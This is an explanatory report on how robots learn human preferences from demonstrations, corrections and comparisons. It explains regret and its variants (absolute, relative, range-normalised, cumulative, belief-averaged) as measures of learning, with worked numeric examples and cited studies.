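# Regret as a Measure of How Well a Robot Has Learned a Person's Preferences

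## What does a robot estimate when it learns what a person wants?

Reward learning is the part of robotics that deals with robots whose instructions are incomplete. A designer gives the robot a task, such as carrying a cup to a table, and a list of properties of the motion that might matter. The robot estimates how much each property matters to a person from that person's behaviour, and plans its motion accordingly. A common measure of how well it has learned is regret, the value the person loses, by their own standards, when the robot carries out the motion it has learned instead of the one they would have liked best.

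### A score for a whole motion

A robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table, with an open laptop under the direct route and a person sitting to one side of it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) ran simulations and user studies on household tasks of this kind in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The arm can follow many different trajectories to the table. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole motion from start to goal, treated as a single object that one can score.

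The score depends on features, written Φ(ξ), which are measured properties of the trajectory. Suppose there are three of them here, namely the length of the path, how much of it passes over the laptop, and how close it comes to the person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ)

A negative weight means that the person prefers less of that feature. The true weights, θ*, describe this particular person, and the robot has no direct access to them. These weights differ between people and can change from task to task, or even from day to day, as Losey and colleagues note. *CRED* (2026) includes a tabletop task in which each point of the path above electronics has a weight of −2.0, path length has a weight of −1.0, and each point above fruit or accessories has a weight of −0.1.

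The example below uses invented figures for three candidate motions. The straight path goes over the laptop, the inside detour passes between the laptop and the person, and the outside detour takes a longer route far from both. The column headings give the weights for length, laptop and person, in that order.

| Trajectory | Length | Over laptop | Near person | Score under (−1, 0, 0) | Score under (−1, −2, −0.3) | Score under (−1, −2, −1) |
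|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **−0.50** | −2.13 | −2.20 |
| Inside detour | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.70 | **−0.88** | −1.30 |
| Outside detour | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | **−1.00** |

The straight path is best for a person who cares only about speed. If the person also strongly dislikes having coffee above the laptop, the inside detour is best. If they also mind having the robot arm close to them, the outside detour is best.

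The linear model is fairly flexible, because a feature can be any function of the whole trajectory, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. But in one of Bıyık's experiments, where people taught a robot a variant of mini-golf with eight targets of different value, the best shot under a linear score always landed near a corner of the area the robot could reach, whatever the person's favourite target was. Bıyık used a more flexible function for that task. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that nobody has to write down the features in advance. The linear score is still in use, though, and regret is easiest to define for it.

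### From weights to motion

A weight vector moves nothing by itself. The robot also needs a planner, a procedure that takes a set of weights and returns the trajectory that scores best under them:

ξ = arg max θ̂ · Φ(ξ), over all trajectories the arm can carry out

θ̂ stands for the estimated weights, the robot's single best guess at θ*. If the planner received θ*, it would return the person's ideal trajectory. So learning has two outputs, a weight vector and the motion the planner computes from it.

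Different weight vectors can lead the planner to the same trajectory. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes every score but not the ranking of trajectories, so the planner's choice depends only on the vector's direction. Some researchers therefore fix its length. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), for example, keeps all weight vectors on a sphere of radius one. Even vectors that point in different directions can produce the same motion. In the coffee example, if the first two weights stay at −1 and −2, the inside detour scores highest as long as the weight on closeness to the person is milder than −0.5. For any stronger aversion, the outside detour scores highest.

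This is unsurprising with only three trajectories to choose from, but Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe the same pattern where the choice of path is continuous. When a robot plans around an obstacle, a range of weights produces the same path, the tightest feasible detour on one side. The planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length grows large enough, so the motion stays constant over long ranges of weights and then jumps.

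### How behaviour becomes evidence

The person in the chair can teach the arm by demonstration, taking hold of it and guiding it along the outside detour from start to finish. They can also wait until the arm sets off over the laptop and push it aside, which roboticists call a physical correction. Or they can watch two motions and say which one they prefer.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two motions shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have traced, and in a correction, all the pushes they could have given. The robot considers weights more likely if they would make the chosen option a good one, and less likely if they would make it a poor one. A demonstration usually rules out more weights than a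 comparison does because the person chose the trajectory over every alternative instead of just one. The set of options also limits what feedback can reveal. If both motions in a comparison end with the cup on the table, the answer contains no information about how much the person cares that the cup gets there.

Corrections need an extra step, because a push is a force at one moment and the score applies to whole trajectories. Losey and colleagues spread the force along the rest of the planned path, which gives a smoothly bent trajectory that they take to be the one the person intended. They then compare features:

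new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α × (Φ(intended trajectory) − Φ(robot's trajectory))

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the arm starts with the weights (−1, 0, 0), so that only length counts, and the person shoves it off the straight path into something like the inside detour. Length rises by 0.2, exposure of the laptop falls by 0.8 and closeness to the person rises by 0.5. With α = 1 the new weights are (−0.8, −0.8, +0.5). The laptop now counts, as it should. But the robot has also picked up a liking for closeness to the person that nobody meant to teach, simply because the shove happened to go that way.

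Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most, which in this example gives (−1, −0.8, 0). They tested the idea on a simulated user, a program with known weights that stands in for a person. Its corrections were meant to lower the cup but also tended to pull it towards the user's body. The simulated user had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when the robot updated every weight, and during 3.56 when it updated only one.

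### Noisy choices and the robot's belief

People make slips, and sometimes they hardly care which of two motions they get. The usual model therefore makes better options more probable without making them certain. If the robot shows trajectories A and B, the probability that a person with weights θ picks A is

P(A | θ) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

with both scores computed under θ. In words, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. The number β, the rationality coefficient, says how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and as β grows they almost always pick the higher score. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a modest assumption, that people settle for something close to the best on average and are otherwise as unpredictable as they can be. Researchers also run it in reverse to make artificial teachers: *Robots That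 Know What to Ask* (2026) generates demonstrations from simulated people who obey this model. What the formula leaves out is error that leans one way. Bıyık cites evidence that people in risky situations are consistently too cautious or too bold, and no value of β describes that.

The robot's belief is a probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, the robot updates this distribution using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to one.

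new belief(θ) ∝ P(answer | θ) × old belief(θ)

Suppose the robot considers only the three weight vectors from the table, starts by giving each a probability of 1/3, and assumes β is 10. It first shows the person the straight path and the inside detour, and they pick the inside detour. It then shows them the two detours, and they pick the outside one.

| Weights (length, laptop, person) | Motion the planner returns | Belief at the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
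|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | Straight path | 33% | 6% | under 1% |
| (−1, −2, −0.3) | Inside detour | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| (−1, −2, −1) | Outside detour | 33% | 47% | 80% |

The first answer nearly rules out the idea that only length matters. It doesn't separate the other two candidates, since anyone who minds coffee above a laptop would answer the same way. Separating them takes a question for which they predict different answers. With β = 1, the same two answers would leave the leading candidate at only 42%, so how fast the robot becomes confident depends a good deal on how reliable it assumes the person is.

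If the person is perfectly reliable, each answer divides the space of weights along a flat boundary through the origin and rules out the weights on one side. Real systems have to consider far more than three candidates. Some approximate the belief with a large sample of weight vectors. Losey and colleagues need an estimate while the person's hand is still on the robot's arm, so they keep only the most probable one, θ̂, instead of the whole distribution.

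### Why not simply ask for the weights?

The person can't simply tell the robot that the laptop counts twice as much as path length, because they can't see how the designer scaled the features, which determines what "twice as much" means, or which paths the arm has available, which determines the consequences. According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, people may not even be able to introspect on the rewards behind tasks that involve human interaction. Experts have trouble too. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that designing rewards is difficult in practice and that judging whether a finished one is correct is as much of a problem.

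Demonstrations don't require a person to supply numbers, but they do require skill. An arm with many joints is hard to steer, and the robot mistakes a clumsy demonstration for a strange preference. People also don't always want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık mentions a finding that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive. A person can say which of two motions looks better without any skill with the arm or any arithmetic.

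The drawback of comparisons is that each one gives the robot very little information. When the robot picks the question, an answer yields at most one bit on average, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. Mirenzi and Admoni get around this limit by letting the person choose the pair, since someone who already knows the answer can pick a more informative example. In their simulations, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot's belief needed about half as many rounds.

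### Check the weights or check the motion?

Suppose the teaching is over and, for the moment, that the person's true weights θ* are known to be (−1, −2, −1). Whether the robot has learned them depends on how we judge its estimate, θ̂. Wilde and Alonso-Mora observe that the problem is usually stated as finding the best possible estimate of the person's weights, without defining what makes an estimate good. One option is to measure how far θ̂ is from θ*. Another is to use regret, which is based on how the motion planned with θ̂ scores with the person.

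The coffee example shows that an estimate closer to the true weight can produce worse behaviour. An estimate of −5 for the weight on closeness is far from the true −1, but the arm still takes the ideal outside detour. An estimate of −0.4 is much closer, but it sends the arm past the person's elbow. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) criticises methods that set out to learn the weights because they can use questions to distinguish between weight vectors that lead to the same behaviour. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors directly describes how well the robot has learned the person's reward, but unless the match is perfect, it doesn't directly indicate how good the robot's behaviour is.

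Checking the weights can still be useful, because the robot can reuse them in the next kitchen, whereas a motion is specific to one table and one laptop. Checking the motion also requires computing it, which can take a lot of computation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates the learned reward rather than the behaviour it produces, partly because finding the optimal behaviour is intractable in its environments. It tests how the learned reward ranks a large set of trajectories, and argues that looking only at the top-ranked one ignores the rest of the information in the reward.

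Some studies report both kinds of measure, and the two can favor different methods. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people take turns with an artificial teacher to teach a simulated learner. In some conditions, the learner showed the person what it had already learned, either through a summary of its average belief or through an example chosen to correct that person's outdated picture of it. The tailored examples led to a closer final match between learned and true weights than the summaries did, but they did not lead participants to remove more regret in their own rounds of teaching. This is not a clean comparison of the measures, because they cover different parts of the teaching, but the choice of measure affects whether the tailored examples seem worth using.

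## How is regret over trajectories calculated?

Regret is the difference between two scores, and both use the person's weights. One score belongs to the ideal trajectory and the other to the trajectory the robot comes up with:

regret = θ* · Φ(ideal trajectory) − θ* · Φ(robot's trajectory)

The estimated weights θ̂ affect regret only by determining which trajectory the robot follows, so they don't appear in the formula. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* therefore treats regret as a function of two weight vectors, one for planning the motion and one for scoring it.

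### An example with three trajectories

Suppose a task allows only three motions, A, B and C, and has two features. The person likes both features equally, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The robot overrates the first feature and estimates the weights as (0.7, 0.3).

| Trajectory | Features | Score under the true weights | Score under the estimated weights | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.60 | **0.76** | 0.1 |
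| B | (0.7, 0.7) | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.1 |

B is the ideal trajectory, but the planner returns A because A scores best under the estimate. The person loses 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.1. The calculation doesn't use A's estimated score of 0.76.

We get the same number if we subtract the features first and then apply the weights. Compared with B, trajectory A has 0.3 more of the first feature and 0.5 less of the second. With both weights at 0.5, A gains 0.15 and loses 0.25, so its regret is 0.1. Trajectory C also has a regret of 0.1, although it errs in the opposite direction, so we can't tell from regret alone what the robot got wrong. Losey and colleagues therefore also report how far the cup's tilt and its height above the table were from ideal.

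If the planner is exact, regret can't be negative, because the ideal trajectory is the best of all those the arm can carry out, including the robot's. Regret can be zero even when the two trajectories differ, if they score the same under the true weights. If the planner only approximates the best trajectory, the one it finds may score worse than the robot's, which makes the calculated regret negative.

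Regret also depends on which weights are used to score the trajectories. If the person's true weights were (0.7, 0.3) and the robot had estimated (0.5, 0.5), the robot would choose B where A was ideal, and the regret would be 0.06 instead of 0.1. So regret is not a distance between weight vectors in the ordinary sense, since a distance is the same in both directions.

### The motion learned and the motion carried out

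When a person corrects the arm while it moves, the formula could apply to two trajectories, and Losey and colleagues compute regret for both. For final regret, the planner uses the robot's weights at the end of the task to compute a complete trajectory from start to goal, which the arm need not perform. For executed regret, they score the path the arm physically took, including its motion before the person intervened.

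Suppose the arm starts along A, and halfway through, the person's push changes the estimate enough for the planner to switch to B. If each feature builds up evenly along the path, the executed motion has features (0.85, 0.45), halfway between those of A and B, and scores 0.65. The executed regret is 0.05, but the final regret is zero.

A robot that learns nothing can also have low executed regret if the person physically forces it along the ideal path, but its final regret stays as high as it was at the start. Losey and colleagues include a penalty for human effort in the reward they assume people have, but their regret formulas count only the features of the task and so leave out this effort. They report force and interaction time separately.

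Final regret better measures what the robot has learned, while executed regret is closer to what the person experienced. In one user study, updating one weight at a time led to lower final regret on the harder task, but executed regret was similar overall for the two ways of updating. If a paper reports only "regret" after an experiment with corrections, readers can't tell which kind was measured.

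### What counts as a large regret?

A regret of 0.1 means little without some idea of how high the scores in the task can go. There are two common ways to put it in proportion. Relative regret compares the robot's score with the ideal score:

relative regret = 1 − (robot's score ÷ ideal score)

For trajectory A this is 1 − 0.6/0.7, or about 0.14, so the person gets about 14% less than they could have. Range-normalised regret instead divides the absolute regret by the difference between the best and worst scores in the task. Here the best score is 0.7 and the worst is 0.6, so the range is 0.1 and trajectory A has a normalised regret of 1, the highest possible value.

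The three figures describe the same mistake. They also respond differently to changes that do not affect the robot's behaviour, as the next table shows for a robot that carries out A.

| Version of the task | Ideal score | Robot's score | Absolute regret | Relative regret | Range-normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 10 added to every score | 10.7 | 10.6 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1 |
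| Both true weights doubled | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| A fourth trajectory available, with score 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A designer could add 10 to every score without noticing, for instance by giving a bonus for reaching the goal. Every trajectory that reaches the goal earns the bonus, so it doesn't change which motion is best. But it lowers relative regret from 14% to under 1%, which makes a mediocre robot look excellent.

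Doubling the weights doesn't change the planner's choice either, but it doubles absolute regret. An average of absolute regret over many simulated users therefore gives more influence to users with longer weight vectors. Fixing the length of all weight vectors, as Mirenzi and Admoni do, removes that problem but doesn't help with the scale of the features, which the designer also chooses.

Neither change affects range-normalised regret, but it depends on the worst trajectory, which may be one that no robot would ever follow. In the last row of the table, adding a useless fourth option lowers it from 1 to 0.14. It now equals relative regret, because relative regret takes the worst score to be zero. Finding the worst trajectory also requires solving a second planning problem. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* uses the same range, under the name maximum reward gap, to determine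 how far a simulated user moves a slider to show how much better one motion is than another. The robot can't compute the gap while it is learning, because that would require the true weights.

Another option is to set zero at random behaviour instead of the worst behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people compare motions, rescales performance so that random actions would earn 0 and the best possible actions would earn 1, and counts anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. In the three-trajectory task, a robot that picked at random would average 0.63 before rescaling. Trajectory A would get −0.5 on the rescaled measure, which is worse than picking at random.

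The choice between absolute and relative regret can reverse a comparison between two robots. For example, two robots might be tested on one task where the ideal score is 10 and another where it is 1. The first robot loses 1 point on the big task and nothing on the small one, while the second loses nothing on the big task and half a point on the small one. The second robot has the lower average absolute regret (0.25 against 0.5), but the first has the lower average relative regret (5% against 25%). Neither ranking is wrong, because the absolute average counts a point equally on every task, while the relative average counts the tasks as equally important. Readers can calculate either figure if a study gives the best, worst and achieved scores for each task.

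### Costs and negative scores

Because relative regret divides a motion's score by the ideal score, it gives worse motions lower regret when scores are negative, as they are whenever the features are things a person dislikes. In the coffee task of the previous section, the outside detour was ideal with a score of −1.00, and the inside detour scored −1.30. Dividing −1.30 by −1.00 gives 1.3, so the inside detour's relative regret would be −0.3. The straight path over the laptop is much worse, with a score of −2.20, but its relative regret would be even lower, at −1.2.

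Wilde and Alonso-Mora avoid this by inverting the ratio for negative scores. The inside detour then has a relative regret of 1 − 1.00/1.30, or 0.23, and the straight path 0.55. In one of their examples, a simulated vehicle has to follow a smooth curve to a goal. The best path scores −5.84 with the user, and two imperfect estimates lead to paths that score −5.92 and −6.36. These paths have absolute regrets of 0.08 and 0.52, and relative regrets of about 1% and 8% with the ratio inverted.

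If some scores are positive and others negative, inverting the ratio doesn't help. For example, if we subtract 0.65 from every score in the three-trajectory task, the ideal trajectory scores 0.05 and A scores −0.05, so relative regret is 2, or a loss of 200%. If the ideal score is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Wilde and Alonso-Mora say that such scores need normalising first, which again requires choosing the bottom of the scale. Absolute regret needs no special treatment in any of these cases.

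*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* starts from costs instead of rewards, so lower is better, and defines regret as a ratio:

regret = cost of the robot's path ÷ cost of the ideal path

Both costs use the true weights, and a perfect path has a regret of 1 rather than 0. To evaluate what the robot has learned, the paper subtracts 1 and calls the result the path error. If we drop the minus signs from the coffee scores to treat them as costs, the inside detour has a regret of 1.3 and a path error of 0.3, while the straight path has a path error of 1.2. Path error has no upper limit, whereas relative regret with the inverted ratio stays below 1. The two measures are nearly equal for small errors but diverge for large ones.

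The same paper switches to one minus the ratio for its driving experiments, where the scores are rewards. Readers comparing numbers across papers, or even within this one, have to check which form is used.

### Origins in route planning

The cost-ratio paper takes the idea of regret from research on robust shortest paths, where a planner chooses a route while the cost of each stretch of road is uncertain. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016) describe the standard version in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*. Each stretch has a lowest and a highest possible cost, and a scenario assigns each stretch one cost in that range. The regret of a route in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best route in that scenario. The planner wants the route whose largest regret over all scenarios is as small as possible.

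Suppose a motorway takes between 20 and 60 minutes, depending on traffic, and a back road takes between 50 and 55. A planner that minimises the worst-case time picks the back road, since 55 minutes is less than 60. But the back road could take 35 minutes longer than the motorway when traffic is light, while the motorway can never take more than 10 minutes longer than the back road. Min-max regret therefore picks the motorway. Gilbert and Spanjaard present it as the less conservative criterion for this sort of reason.

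A given route's regret is greatest when every stretch on it has its highest possible cost and every other stretch has its lowest. Similarly, Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that a robot trajectory's absolute regret is a convex function of the true weights, so if each weight lies between known limits, the regret of a fixed trajectory is greatest when every weight is at one of its limits. Finding the route with the smallest maximum regret is much harder, and no efficient exact method is known for most problems of this kind. A faster alternative is to plan with the midpoint of each cost range, which gives a route whose maximum regret is at most twice the smallest achievable.

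In reward learning, the weights take the place of the road costs. An experimenter who knows the true weights has only one scenario to consider, so regret measures performance directly, without maximising over scenarios. A robot that does not know the weights has to consider the worst case when it reasons about regret.

### Regret over a series of tasks

A second line of work uses regret to follow a learner over time. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, had web search in mind. In each round a system shows the user a result, such as a ranked list of pages, and the user responds with a somewhat better one, for example by clicking on pages further down. The system's regret in that round is the usefulness of the best possible result minus the usefulness of the one it showed. Shivaswamy and Joachims average this over T rounds:

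average regret = (1/T) × the sum of the regrets in rounds 1 to T

Their learning rule is the update for physical corrections from the previous section, with a step size of 1 and the user's improved result in place of the intended trajectory. Although the system never receives a numerical score, its average regret has a guaranteed upper bound.

The argument takes a few steps. Let R be the greatest length a feature vector can have, so that an update, the difference between two such vectors, has a length of at most 2R. The system showed the result that scored best under its current weights, so the update never points in the direction of those weights, though it can be at a right angle to them. Starting from zero, the weight vector can therefore be no longer than 2R√T after T rounds. Meanwhile, its dot product with the true weights equals the total improvement the user has supplied. A dot product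 can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T times the length of θ*. Now suppose that each response closes at least a fraction κ of the gap between the system's result and the best one. The total regret is then at most 1/κ times the total improvement, which gives

average regret ≤ 2R‖θ*‖ / (κ√T)

where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. To halve this limit, the system needs four times as many rounds. Responses that close less of the gap add an extra term. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no learning rule can guarantee a faster rate for every problem of this kind. And because the limit is on absolute regret, it doubles when the true weights do.

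Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied this measure to robot trajectories in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. A two-armed Baxter robot moved groceries at a checkout, where people might want it to keep a knife away from bystanders or move a heavy item around a fragile one. The user could click on a better motion in a ranked list or move one point of the planned path by hand. Regret was again an average over tasks, here of how much lower the robot's trajectory scored than the best one on the user's scoring function. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody observes this function, so they can prove a limit on regret but can't calculate it for a particular user's robot.

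*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) describes a later version of the method, in which users first watch the proposed motion in a simulator because early proposals can be far from what they want. A bad proposal counts towards average regret even if the real arm never carries it out.

Researchers in online learning often report the sum of the regrets, called cumulative regret, instead of the average. Suppose a robot faces the three-trajectory task five times and chooses A, A, B, B and B. Its cumulative regret is 0.2 and its average regret is 0.04, but the regret of its final choice is zero. Cumulative regret never goes down, because it includes every early mistake. Average regret falls as the robot keeps choosing B, even though it learns nothing more after the third task. Both measures suit a robot that works while it learns. If the teaching happens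 in a separate session beforehand, the early mistakes matter less and the regret of the final choice is more relevant.

### Regret as a theory of how people choose

So far, regret has been a way for an outsider to grade a robot. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use regret to explain how people compare two short pieces of motion, or segments. They propose that people prefer the segment that departs less from the best possible behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is Knox and colleagues' term for the reward collected during the segment.

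If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret(segment) = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

where V is the most reward one can still earn from a given position. Imagine a robot five steps from its goal that loses a point for every step. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random. The first segment leaves the robot three steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second leaves it seven steps away, with a regret of 4. If we put these regrets into the noisy-choice formula in place of scores, with a minus sign because less regret is better, and set β to 1, people should prefer the first segment about 98% of the time.

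The two theories make the same predictions for the comparisons in the previous section. Both motions started in the same place and ran to the end of the task, so V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero. The difference in regret is therefore the difference in score. The theories' predictions differ only when people judge fragments or motions with different starting points.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made according to regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, and that comparisons made according to partial return sometimes are not. They also collected people's choices in a simple grid world, which the regret model predicted better than the partial return model did. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), covers the case where people choose by regret but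 the learning algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and treats that as the reward.

Judging a segment by its regret is hard, though, because people have to recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues expect them to do this less reliably where they have little expertise. People also have to ignore luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it has a regret of 0.9 whether or not it wins, because the decision was equally poor either way. Someone who judges by results would approve of buying the winning ticket. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat judging by results as a separate model, which matches the regret model only when chance plays no part.

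Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested whether people can learn to choose by regret. Participants first learned the rules and rewards of a grid-world delivery game. Some then learned to calculate the regret of a segment before labelling 50 pairs of segments from the same game. Their choices fitted the regret model better than those of an untrained group, and reward functions learned from these choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The improvement disappeared when participants trained in the delivery game had to apply the method in a new game with different rewards, although training in partial return did carry over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out and the participants who learned it reported more trouble concentrating. The groups were small, with ten people each in the first experiment, so the failure to carry over is not strong evidence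 that such training can't work.

None of this affects the use of regret to evaluate the robot, because an experimenter can compute the value lost under θ* whether the person who taught the robot was comparing regrets, partial returns or something else.

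## What does regret mean while the robot is still unsure of the weights?

A robot that is unsure of the weights holds a belief over many candidate weight vectors, and each may lead the planner to a different trajectory. To calculate regret, we must choose which trajectory to evaluate and which weights to evaluate it with. Researchers make this choice differently and use "regret" for at least four quantities.

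### Four figures from one belief

In the previous section's three-trajectory task, the true weights were (0.5, 0.5) and B was ideal. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the true weights, 0.3 to (0.7, 0.3), and 0.1 to (0.3, 0.7). The planner would return B for the first candidate, A for the second, and C for the third. The table shows how much each trajectory would lose if each candidate were the true one.

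| Trajectory | Loss under (0.5, 0.5), probability 0.6 | Loss under (0.7, 0.3), probability 0.3 | Loss under (0.3, 0.7), probability 0.1 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.092 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

The simplest option is to average the candidate weights and plan once with the result. The mean weights are (0.54, 0.46), which give B a score of 0.70, A 0.63 and C 0.57. The arm follows B, so the regret of the mean plan is 0, and this is the person's loss if the robot plans this way.

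A good mean can hide a lot of uncertainty, however. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that a single well-chosen comparison can leave a learner with a mean that points in exactly the right direction, even though the learner is still highly uncertain. The mean plan would then have no regret after one answer. They therefore average over the belief, and credit this step to Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*. In this report's notation, their formula is

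belief-averaged regret = E[θ* · Φ(ξ for θ*) − θ* · Φ(ξ for θ)]

where "ξ for θ" is the trajectory the planner returns for the weights θ, and E is the average over all θ in the belief. In the example this is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. A robot that drew one candidate at random from its belief and acted on it would lose this much on average.

Habibian and colleagues summarise what a robot has learned by taking the mean and spread of the features across the same set of trajectories, one for each candidate. The robot chooses questions that convey this summary to the person. In one of their examples, a robot putting away dishes is certain where to stack them but unsure how high to carry them, so the spread is zero for stacking and 0.3 for height. In the three-trajectory task, the mean features are (0.74, 0.58), which score 0.66 under the true weights. This is 0.04 below the ideal 0.70,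 the same belief-averaged regret as before.

But no trajectory in the task has those features, and a robot that follows its mean plan never loses the 0.04. Belief-averaged regret can also be lower than the regret of the mean plan. Suppose the true weights were (0.7, 0.3) and the belief gave them a probability of 0.4, with the other 0.6 on (0.5, 0.5). The mean plan would still be B, with a regret of 0.06, but the belief-averaged regret would be 0.036, because the robot would sometimes draw the true weights.

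Calculating either of these figures requires the true weights. Without them, the robot can still assume that each candidate in turn is the true one and calculate how much its plan would lose. For B, the average loss, called the self-assessed expected regret, is 0.024, and the largest loss, called the self-assessed worst-case regret, is 0.06.

| Quantity | Trajectory graded | Weights used to grade it | Needs the true weights? | Value |
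|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of the mean plan | B | True weights | Yes | 0 |
| Belief-averaged regret | The plan for each candidate | True weights | Yes | 0.04 |
| Self-assessed expected regret | B | Each candidate, then averaged | No | 0.024 |
| Self-assessed worst-case regret | B | The candidate under which B loses most | No | 0.06 |

When scores are linear in the weights, the mean plan, which is the trajectory that scores best under the mean weights, always has the lowest self-assessed expected regret. This is because a trajectory's average score over the belief equals its score under the mean weights, and the average ideal score is the same whichever trajectory the robot picks.

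The mean plan doesn't always have the lowest worst-case regret. If the robot gave the weights (0.7, 0.3) a probability of 0.9 and (0.3, 0.7) a probability of 0.1, the mean plan would be A, with an expected loss of 0.032 and a worst-case loss of 0.32. Trajectory B would lose 0.06 under either set of weights, which is worse on average but much better in the worst case. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a good average may not be enough where mistakes have serious consequences.

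### Confident and wrong

A robot can underestimate its regret if its belief about the weights is wrong. Suppose the person's true weights are (0.3, 0.7), but the robot gives (0.7, 0.3) a probability of 0.9 and (0.5, 0.5) a probability of 0.1. It plans A and calculates an expected regret of 0.01 and a worst case of 0.1, but the true regret is 0.32. Using the worst case doesn't protect the person here because the robot gives the true weights no probability.

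If the robot were certain of (0.7, 0.3), both self-assessed figures would be zero. They shrink as the belief narrows, even if it narrows around the wrong weights. A robot can become confident in the wrong weights by assuming that people answer more reliably than they do, or by mistaking a consistent bias in their answers for a preference. The robot's calculation doesn't reveal the error, but an experimenter who knows θ* would see it because the belief-averaged regret would be 0.29.

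The error can also go the other way. In the original example, the robot's expected regret is 0.024 although its plan is already ideal.

### Choosing questions by regret

A robot can use its own estimates of regret to decide what to ask. Wilde, Kulić and Smith describe a way to do this in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*:

1. The robot draws a set of weight vectors at random and plans the best path for each.
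2. For each pair of weight vectors, it calculates how much the first path would lose if the second weights were true, and how much the second path would lose if the first weights were true. It adds the two regrets.
3. It multiplies the sum by the probability of each of the two weight vectors under its current belief.
4. It shows the person the two paths with the highest result and asks which they prefer.
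5. It updates its belief and returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of questions, it plans a path with the mean weights.

With the three candidates above, the robot has three questions to choose from. The table uses differences in score for simplicity, but the ratios used in the paper's driving experiments would rank the questions the same way.

| Question | Sum of the two regrets | Product of the two probabilities | Result |
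|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| A or C? | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.019 |
| B or C? | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.010 |

The robot asks about A and B because it already considers C's weights unlikely. If all the candidates were equally likely, it would ask about A and C first, since confusing those two would cause the most regret.

When updating the probabilities, the algorithm assumes that people give the answer that fits their weights with a fixed probability, 0.85 in the experiments, however similar the two paths are. If the person picks B, the probabilities change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13. The self-assessed expected regret of B falls by half, from 0.024 to 0.012. The worst case stays at 0.06, because an answer that might be a mistake can't rule out any candidate. This is why the third step needs the probabilities. If people never made mistakes, the robot could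 drop every weight vector that contradicts an answer and search the rest for the pair with the highest regret, but that search is a non-convex problem and generally hard to solve.

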